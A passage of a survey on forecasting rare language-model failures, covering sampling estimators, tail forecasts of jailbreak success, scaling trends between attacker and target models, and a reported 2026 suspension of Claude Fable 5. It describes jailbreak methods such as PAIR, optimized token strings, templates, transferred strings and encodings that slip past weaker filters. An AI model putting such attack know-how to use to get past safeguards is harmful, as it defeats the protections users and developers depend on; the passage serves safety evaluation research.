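The method runs the model on n random inputs and records the final activations. It then whitens the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing everything else, and pairs every first part with every second part, including parts from different inputs. The estimate of q is the share of these n² combinations in which the target token scores highest. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million combinations, so the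 method can detect events far rarer than one in 10,000.

Suppose whitened activations have only two numbers. The first is the part favouring the target token, and the target wins only if this number exceeds the absolute value of the second by more than 2. Three inputs give activations of (3, 2), (1, 0) and (0, −3), and the target wins on none of them. But combining the first number from the first input with the second number from the second input gives (3, 0), where the target wins. This is the only winning combination of the nine, so the estimate is 1/9.

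The pairing can give a wrong estimate because it treats the two parts as independent. Whitening removes correlation, but two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the example, a first number as large as 3 might occur only when the second number is also large. The point (3, 0) would then never occur in the real model, and the estimate of 1/9 would be far too high.

### Searching for inputs

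Importance sampling is the alternative. It draws inputs from a biased distribution that produces the target token more often, and then corrects for the bias. Each success counts as

(probability of the input under the original distribution) / (probability under the biased one)

If an input has a one-in-a-million chance under the original distribution and a one-in-ten chance under the biased one, each success with it counts as 0.00001. The input should appear about 100 times in 1,000 biased samples, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

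The hard part is finding a biased distribution that produces the target token at all. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried two searches guided by gradients, which show how changing a token would affect the target's score. One chose the token at each position separately, and the other changed a whole input step by step. Search was more accurate than methods that extrapolated from activations, and both kinds of method beat ordinary sampling.

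### When the search finds nothing

That ranking did not hold in a later test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same small models and input distributions, with target probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the searches often found no input that produced the token and estimated its probability as exactly zero.

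Wu and Hilton's main measure of error is infinite when a method estimates zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. A developer estimating a real rare failure would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu left the estimates unadjusted and used a measure that stays finite at zero. These differences probably explain part of the change in ranking.

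An estimate of zero is a particularly bad error for safety because a developer could mistake it for evidence that the failure cannot happen. Estimates based on search therefore share some of the weakness of the attack searches they were meant to improve on.

Parulekar and Liu's own method searches among activations instead of texts. It scores each activation by the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token, so the score is negative when another token ranks first. The method starts with a large group of typical activations, discards those with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes a score below the current threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so it can be very small even when a large share survives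 every round. For example, if half survive each of 30 rounds, the estimate is 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion.

Search often gives an estimate of zero, while quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest events. The new sampler is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token, and it badly underestimates the probabilities of some tokens. When Parulekar and Liu gave about the same penalty to overestimates and underestimates of the same factor, the new sampler beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better.

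Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor worried about catastrophes may prefer the method that errs high. An underestimate can lead to the release of a dangerous model, while an overestimate may only lead to unnecessary tests. But an upward bias is an unreliable safety margin if nobody knows how large it is for the model in question. An accurate estimate plus a chosen margin would be better, if the estimates varied little enough to allow it.

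The new sampler makes strong assumptions too. It draws activations from a fitted bell-shaped curve with heavy tails and, by default, treats the whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. The sampler can also produce activations that no actual text would. The reference values are uncertain because a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

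The larger limitation is that nobody has shown these methods work for jailbreaks. The tests concern a single next token, whereas a harmful answer can take thousands of forms. Parulekar and Liu also say they haven't tested whether their results hold in modern models, which are much larger.

### Estimates without samples

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center, which has since turned to even simpler networks. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's internal structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

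Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, found support for the idea in networks with random weights. They calculated how each layer would change a description of the input distribution, without running any inputs through the network. The description consisted of averages, covariances and, in the more accurate versions, further statistics that measure departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method was more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases reducing the squared error by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer.

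This is the closest anyone has come to estimating rare failures from weights alone, but the networks were untrained. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and a jailbreak depends on that structure. The inputs also came from a simple mathematical distribution, and nobody has a formula for the prompts that people send to a chatbot. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the centre is "a long way" from training leading models with such methods. The long-term plan, according to the centre's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

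### Extrapolating from failed attacks

Jones and colleagues used a more practical method that works on full-sized models but needs attack prompts. Failed attacks differ greatly in their elicitation probability (the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour), so a test in which every attack fails can still show how close the model came to failing.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 attack prompts and has measured each one's elicitation probability, p. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

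ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, and any score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. They then take the ten highest scores. The highest of 1,000 marks roughly the level that one prompt in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest marks the level that one in 100 reaches. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

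log S(ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the level that only one prompt in n reaches, set S(ψ) to 1/n. The left side becomes −log n, and solving for the score gives

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b instead, which appears to be a slip.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, one of which produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that pattern, but the theory does not guarantee it.

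For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that the one-in-100 prompt succeeds 0.1% of the time and the one-in-1,000 prompt succeeds 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, −log p is 6.91 for the first and 4.61 for the second, so it has fallen by a factor of 1.5. A straight line in ψ means that −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

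| Prompts | −log p | Elicitation probability of the top prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

The forecast for the one-in-100,000 prompt is therefore about 13%. The formula as printed would give about 99%. Multiplying the probability by ten at each step would give 100% at this point and values above 100% at later steps.

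The same line can also show how common it is for a prompt to work at least half the time. Setting p to 50% and solving for n gives about one prompt in 47 million. Jones and colleagues also combine the forecast tail with the measured probabilities to estimate aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when a model answers each of many prompts once.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared it with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line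 to the top ten.

| | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error (base 10) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

A log error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten, so an average of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. With the top-ten method, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 3,000. Many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average error was under 2 percentage points, so most of these misses would not have changed a decision. But a developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is badly wrong.

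Forecasts were more accurate with more test prompts. With 900 prompts used to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts tended to err high, which is safer than the baseline's tendency to err low, although about a third of them still understated the risk.

Most of these results concern a narrow kind of failure. To save computation, Jones and colleagues usually measured the chance that the model would write one fixed sentence of instructions word for word, or a key word within that sentence. In a smaller test, closer to a real jailbreak, they sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere. The average log error was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5, but because many of these probabilities were large, the average error was still 17 percentage points. The forecasts were right 75%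 of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Checking for a key word is also a crude test, since an answer can mention a substance without giving useful instructions.

The forecasts can also help with red-teaming. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between two models for writing attacks, a cheap one and a better, more expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better use of a fixed budget in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

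### Cheaper elicitation probabilities

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling is expensive, which is why Jones and colleagues mostly relied on fixed sentences. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. This time the randomness is in the answers, since the prompt stays fixed. They steered the model's activations along its refusal direction to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by

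(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

If the unsafe version is 100 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a success. On five small models, this method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

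The method needs the model's weights, and it can miss harmful answers that the original model might write but the unsafe version rarely writes. Its accuracy also depends on the judge. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a prompt that never produces a harmful answer will appear to have an elicitation probability of 0.01%.

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok 3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none intended as a jailbreak. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen 2.5 7B, the probability was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. A low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings of the same request.

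They also used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was an easier test than the one Jones and colleagues ran, because the second set was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split would put wordings of the same request in both.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does not need an unsafe version of the model. It generates many answers at once with the original model, pausing at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

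Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and 98 of them look like refusals. The method might continue with 50 copies drawn from the refusals and 50 from the two unusual answers. The refusal copies would share a weight of 0.98, and the copies of the unusual answers would share 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five copies of the unusual answers end up harmful and none of the refusal copies do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are sorted, but good sorting makes it more precise.

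Early on, sorting by the model's activations worked best. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating the chance of a toxic story, which was about one in 80,000. Sorting by a toxicity score alone needed more samples than ordinary sampling for the same precision. Sorting by activations first and switching to the toxicity score later needed about half as many. The activations therefore indicated how a story would end before the text did.

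They also tested harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 answers per estimate and an automated judge:

| Type of request | Ordinary sampling, 10,000 answers | Liu and colleagues | Angell and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% | 1.79% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% | 2.13% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% | 0.57% |

The new method came closer to the reference values in all three cases, but the first two events are not rare. For the disinformation request, ordinary sampling with 1,024 answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, almost exactly the spread that Liu and colleagues report for their method. Their spread was clearly smaller only for the rarest request, at 0.07 points compared with about 0.16 for ordinary sampling. These comparisons are rough because each request had only five runs.

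The answers sampled with Liu and colleagues' method also remain usable if the definition of harm changes. When they broadened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, their estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference value. Two methods that had concentrated on the original definition, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates that were about 60% too low.

Other researchers are also working on whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a general framework for estimating how often a model writes unusual text and studying what that text is like. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* offers another way to extrapolate to the probability of a rare behaviour. It also notes that the regularity Jones and colleagues found may reflect the variety of prompts in a dataset more than the model's outputs in any one situation. A forecast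 of this kind therefore depends on the source of prompts as well as the model.

### Prompts that the test set lacks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the most thorough examination of the forecasts so far, attributes part of the error to chance, which with ten points tends to make the forecast too high. This fits the finding that only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Another part of the error comes from the shape of the tail. If the true curve bends away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

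The most worrying risk comes from kinds of prompt missing from the test set. Suppose one prompt in 20,000 uses a technique that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 5% chance of including one, while 100,000 prompts from real users would include about five. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from weaker techniques, and a line fitted to those scores can't account for the stronger one. This can happen even when test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution.

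Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. An offensive first word is not a jailbreak, but the result shows that the tendency to forecast too high in the original tests does not hold for every kind of prompt.

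Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model, because a better forecasting formula will not help if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the error in forecasting deployment scores from test scores. In their main experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and a few unusually strong attacks were normally missing from the test set. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the model much less likely to reveal them.

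This could help a developer who has to make many forecasts from small test sets. But the developer must first collect large sets of attacks that include the rare kinds, so the method cannot be used to identify a technique that nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also caution that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure. Their score was based only on the first token of the reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. They checked for this in longer answers from the trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks.

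### Attackers who adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers will not adapt. Both assumptions are reasonable for accidental failures if a developer can test on a sample of recent traffic. They are much less reasonable for jailbreaks, because attackers will change prompts that fail and can share ones that work. A prompt assumed in the forecast to be one in 100,000 may then become one of the most common.

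The forecast highest elicitation probability, which Jones and colleagues call "worst-query risk", describes the worst prompt in a random sample of a given size, so it doesn't measure worst-case robustness either. An attacker who optimises a string of tokens can reach prompts that would never appear in a random sample of any size. Such an attack could therefore work every time even if the forecast is low. Certificates cover these prompts, but only within a few token changes.

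The forecast also covers only the kinds of attack represented in the collection of prompts. It still makes better use of those prompts than an attack success rate does, since even 1,000 failed attacks provide information about how the risk will grow. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast after release by measuring elicitation probabilities on incoming prompts. A developer could then notice the highest probabilities rising as attackers change their methods, possibly before any attack succeeds.

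## Scaling trends: what size, capability and attack effort predict

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues start from hundreds of attacks on the model being forecast. Before anyone attacks a model, its developer can know its number of parameters and its scores on ordinary benchmarks, and may have a rough idea of how skilled and well funded its attackers will be. If these facts predicted average attack success rate (ASR), developers could estimate it before attack testing began.

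### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open models, which the researchers fine-tuned to remove their refusals because safety-trained models often refuse to help with red-teaming. Each attacker used published methods that imitate human red-teamers, such as PAIR, and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The 29 targets included closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each pair, the researchers kept the ASR of the method that worked best.

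They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average ASR rose almost linearly with its score. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and ASR fell steeply once a target scored higher than the strongest attacker. A curve relating each target's score to the highest ASR any attacker achieved against it had an R² of 0.83, so it accounted for 83% of the variation. This figure excludes four early Llama models, which were much more resistant than expected from their scores.

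### Working out a prediction

To compare an attacker with a target, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score s, written as a fraction, to a logit:

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 89% to 99% counts for more than going from 20% to 30%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

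The value of b sets the ASR when attacker and target are equally capable, and k sets how fast the ASR changes as the gap grows. Panfilov and colleagues fitted both separately for each target, using results from all its attackers.

For Llama 3.1 8B, k is 1.45 and b is −0.43. This model scores about 41% on MMLU-Pro, and the strongest attacker, Qwen2.5 72B, scores 62%. Their logits are −0.36 and 0.49, so the gap is 0.85. The logit of the ASR is then 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43, or about 0.80, which corresponds to an ASR of 69%. The same calculation for a weaker attacker and for a second target, with a k of 2.15 and a b of 2.80, gives these predictions:

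| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B (scores 41%) | Qwen2.5 7B (scores 45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (scores 21%) | 14% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (scores 62%) | 69% | 99% |

The stronger attacker breaks both targets more easily, as the trend implies. But the slightly more capable target is much easier to break than the other, the opposite of what comparing their benchmark scores would predict.

These two curves come from attacks on the targets themselves, so they cannot show whether the method works on an untested model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore combined the curves for the Qwen2.5 family and compared the combined curve with closed reasoning models they had not used to fit it. The two matched closely, which is evidence that benchmark scores can forecast ASR. However, the Llama 3 family has a different curve because its models were harder to break, and a developer would not know in advance which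 curve a new model would follow. The individual fits were also poor for some of the most capable targets, with an R² of 0.29 for o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 0.8 for most Qwen2.5 models. All the attackers were weaker than these closed targets, so the data cover only one side of the curve.

### When attackers improve

A released model usually stays the same while the models available to attackers get better. According to the fitted curve, replacing Vicuna 7B with Qwen2.5 72B as the attacker raises the ASR on Llama 3.1 8B from 14% to 69%. A low ASR measured at release can therefore go out of date, and Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

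The trend also implies that an attacker whose ability stays fixed will become less effective against newer models. Panfilov and colleagues applied this to human red-teamers, whom they assumed to score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. They used a k of 1.73 and a b of −0.79, which they describe as the median trend across targets, excluding the four early Llama models. But the individual fits they list for 23 of the remaining targets have medians of 1.45 and 1.23. The choice makes a large difference to the forecast:

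| Target's MMLU-Pro score | ASR with the values they used | ASR with the medians of the listed fits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 91% |
| 89.8% | 31% | 77% |
| 95% | 11% | 53% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 9% |

Both columns fall, so this choice affects the timing of the forecast but not its direction. Human attackers are still effective. At the success rates in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 25 independent tries would produce at least one success about 7% of the time against the most resistant model and 95% of the time against the least resistant. The contest had different tasks and rules, so these figures cannot confirm or refute either column, but the results from that single month span almost the whole range in the table.

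A larger doubt is whether the attacking models are good stand-ins for people. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a human who finds a trick on one request can use it on the next, while their attackers started over with each request. Better attack methods also shifted the curves, letting attackers succeed against stronger targets. MMLU-Pro measures attacking skill only indirectly. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with its scores in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters. A small model trained specifically to write jailbreaks could be a much better attacker than its score suggests.

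### Why capability explained so little in another test

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's red-teaming, reports that capability only weakly predicts resistance to attack. Across leading models, scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only 9.7% of the variance in resistance. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant, but Davies attributes most of the improvement in safeguards to investment by companies.

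The data came from a contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people tried to make 22 models, acting as agents with simulated tools, break their instructions. The organisers, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them on 19 models. Exceptions to any trend were easy to find. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally more robust.

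The R² of 0.097 is uncertain because it comes from so few models. If the calculation used all 19, the data would be compatible with a true value between zero and about 0.45. Even the top of that range is well below 0.83, but the two studies measured different things, so both results can be correct.

One difference is that Panfilov and colleagues included target models that scored as low as 16% on MMLU-Pro, whereas the contest covered only leading models. A relationship that is clear over a wide range of models can almost disappear within a narrow one. Height, for example, predicts success at basketball better in the general population than among professionals.

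The attackers differed too. No attacking model scored above 62%, so the closed targets were on the steep part of the curve, where a small increase in a target's capability lowers ASR considerably. The contest used attacks written by people, who were probably at least as capable as most of the targets in the relevant ways. Against attackers that capable, ASR is already high and changes little as targets improve. Many of the contest's attacks also hid instructions in material the agent read, such as a web page, and being better at science questions may not help much against those.

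Finally, Panfilov and colleagues reduced the influence of safety training by giving every target the same cautious system prompt and leaving the four early Llama models out of the fit because they were unusually resistant. The contest, by contrast, included each model with its developer's own defences. Large differences between those defences can hide an effect of capability.

Davies did not measure how much companies spent, so the explanation based on effort is an inference, though a plausible one. Davies' team needed about 30 times as long to break one model on biological requests as on other harmful requests, and differences in capability between models cannot explain a gap within a single model. The cost of finding a universal jailbreak also varied more than a hundredfold between the leading models in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. According to the UK AI Security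 Institute, greater capability can make a system easier to attack. If a model can decode an encoding that its weaker filter cannot, an attacker can use that encoding to get past the filter.

### Model size and the cost of an attack

The number of parameters is a simpler predictor than a benchmark score, but a less reliable one. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly trained these as classifiers, such as spam filters, and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct label to a wrong one. Strings optimized for each input fooled the smallest model in one family on almost every film review, but the largest on fewer than 20%. On spam, however, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

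The only test of refusals in that study used Qwen2.5 chat models, and the larger ones were consistently harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had safety training, which larger models learn from fewer examples. Size may therefore help mainly by making safety training more effective. If so, it would predict little about a model that had hardly any safety training.

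The amount of compute the attacker used was a much better predictor. ASR rose smoothly as Howe and colleagues used more compute for an attack, both with and without adversarial training. They then measured how much more compute an attacker needs to keep the same ASR when the defender uses more for adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a line, and a slope of 1 would mean that both sides have to increase their compute by the same factor. The slope was below 1 at every model size they tested, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, ten times as much compute for defence would force the attacker to use only about five times as much (10^0.7). Attacks on larger models needed more compute, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually win if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from classifiers far smaller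 than today's leading models.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the cost of real jailbreaks. They calculated how much computation each attack needed, on average, to break half of the requests in HarmBench. These are the results for three Qwen2.5 chat models, in trillions of operations per request:

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | ASR within ten steps, 0.5B and 7B |
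|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% and 97% |
| Fixed templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% and 94% |

Breaking the largest model with an optimized string took 20 times as much effort as breaking the smallest. With templates, which wrap the request in one of eight prewritten disguises, it took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, so the largest model's extra resistance to optimized strings offers little protection in practice.

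Even the twentyfold increase in compute overstates how much harder the larger model is to break. Each step of the string attack runs the target more than 100 times, so the compute it needs is roughly proportional to the target's size. Attacking a model about 15 times as large would therefore take up to 15 times as much compute, even if the attack succeeded after the same number of steps. The fall in ASR from 99% to 73% shows that the larger model resisted better, but by much less than a factor of 20. Attackers can also avoid the extra compute by optimizing a string on a small model and using it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized strings on the 0.5B model and used them on Qwen3 8B, the strings worked on 15% of requests.

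Comparisons across model families also give little assurance that larger models are harder to jailbreak. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that larger models tended to have lower attack success rates (ASR), but with only seven models, the correlation could easily be due to chance (Spearman −0.64, p = 0.12). Mistral 7B had an ASR of 62.0%, about twice the 30.8% of Llama 3.2 3B, which is less than half its size.

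### More attempts and longer prompts

Attackers can also make repeated attempts. Panfilov and colleagues cite two early results: Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law in the number of attempts, and Anil and colleagues found another in the number of examples of harmful answers in a long prompt. Under a simple power law for attempts, the share of requests for which every attempt has failed falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. If that share is 80% after 10 attempts and 40% after 100, it should be 20% after 1,000.

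*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) found that the share of requests still unbroken did not fall by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. In one test, the power-law exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave about 79% of the unbroken requests unbroken, while an exponent of 2 would leave 1%. A power law fitted to a small number of attempts would therefore badly overestimate how many requests remain unbroken after a large number of attempts.

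Biroli's explanation is that requests differ in difficulty in a particular way. Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability e^(−E), where E is the height of that request's barrier. A request with a barrier of 2.3 then gives way on 10% of attempts, and one with a barrier of 4.6 on 1%. If barriers follow a bell curve across requests, the share that survives N attempts is the average of

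(1 − e^(−E))ᴺ

A bell curve has very few extreme values, so there are too few nearly unbreakable requests to sustain a power law. The curve drops even faster once the hardest request in a real test set is the only one likely to remain unbroken. Biroli argues that earlier researchers mistook this faster drop for a change in the law itself.

Biroli fitted the full model, which has five parameters, to as many as 100 variations of each prompt and then forecast the results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 models, the forecast share of unbroken requests was off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier method by Feng and colleagues. In an audit of one model, people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful labels, but the forecasts remained accurate with a stricter judge. The main tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and varied the prompts by adding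 random noise to the model's internal representations of them. The theory does not cover attacks such as PAIR, in which each attempt builds on the last. Like the tail forecasts by Jones and colleagues, it also requires many attacks on the same model before it can forecast anything.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) also revises the trend for long prompts, fitting an S-shaped curve to the success rates of attacks on models that accept both text and images. The curve depends on the number of harmful examples, their share of all the examples, their variety and the strength of the attack. It predicted success rates for combinations that the researchers had not used to fit it, but they still fitted it to results from the same general kind of attack.

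### Time to reason

Many recent models can spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues in which more reasoning lowered ASR, but later results are mixed. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. *REFLECTOR* (2026) reports that several reasoning models built on an 8B Llama model stayed highly vulnerable to PAIR and another persuasion attack, though some were good at mathematics.

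Reasoning helps most clearly with requests whose harmful purpose is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests that they had to piece together from a long text. Greater reasoning effort made the open model gpt-oss-120b safer, especially when the pieces were hard to connect, but the gains diminished and some unsafe answers remained. Reasoning probably does more to help a model recognise a harmful request than to help it refuse one it has already recognised. If so, reasoning time would predict resistance to disguised requests better than resistance to persuasion.

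Capability also affects how much harm a successful jailbreak can do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. Two models with an attack success rate of 5% may pose very different risks, because the stronger model's answers are more useful to an attacker.

### One model after one round of safety training

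Trends describe groups of models much better than individual ones. According to the fits by Panfilov and colleagues, an attacker exactly as capable as its target would have an ASR of about 2% against Llama 2 7B and 95% against Qwen2.5 32B. Without the four early Llama models, the lowest figure is still only 18%. Because the capability gap is zero in every case, these differences come entirely from factors it does not measure, including safety training.

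The effect of safety training is hard to guess too. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published copies from successive stages of training. All four have the same size and learned from the same initial text, but their ASRs within ten steps were very different:

| Version | Optimized string | PAIR | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of the later stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
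| After learning to imitate good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After learning from preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The finished model was considerably easier to jailbreak than the version two stages earlier. Safety training can also have uneven effects. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training had a lower attack success rate than the original under PAIR (75% instead of 98%) but a higher one with an optimized string (67% instead of 36%). Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training used attacks in ordinary language and did not prepare the model for strings of odd tokens. A forecast based on size or benchmark scores would have missed both changes.

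A developer can still use the capability trend to choose attackers for testing, and the fitted curves suggest using ones at least as capable as the target. If Vicuna 7B were the only attacker available for Llama 3.1 8B, the expected ASR of 14% would reflect Vicuna's weakness as an attacker more than Llama's strength as a target.

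## What red-teaming delivers: the Fable 5 suspension

A developer that has found suitable attackers still has to interpret their successes and failures. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed about how to do this. Anthropic and outside testers had attacked the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, at length before release. Three days after release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, at least partly because of a reported jailbreak.

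### Before release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because it is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is safer for general use mainly because of its filters. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch, Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

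Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines as any prompt or program that lets a user work with a model as if it had no safeguards. A bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws, ran for over 1,000 hours without producing one. Another partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

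Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, which each unlock one specific behaviour. The main result therefore concerned universal jailbreaks.

### Two accounts of one bypass

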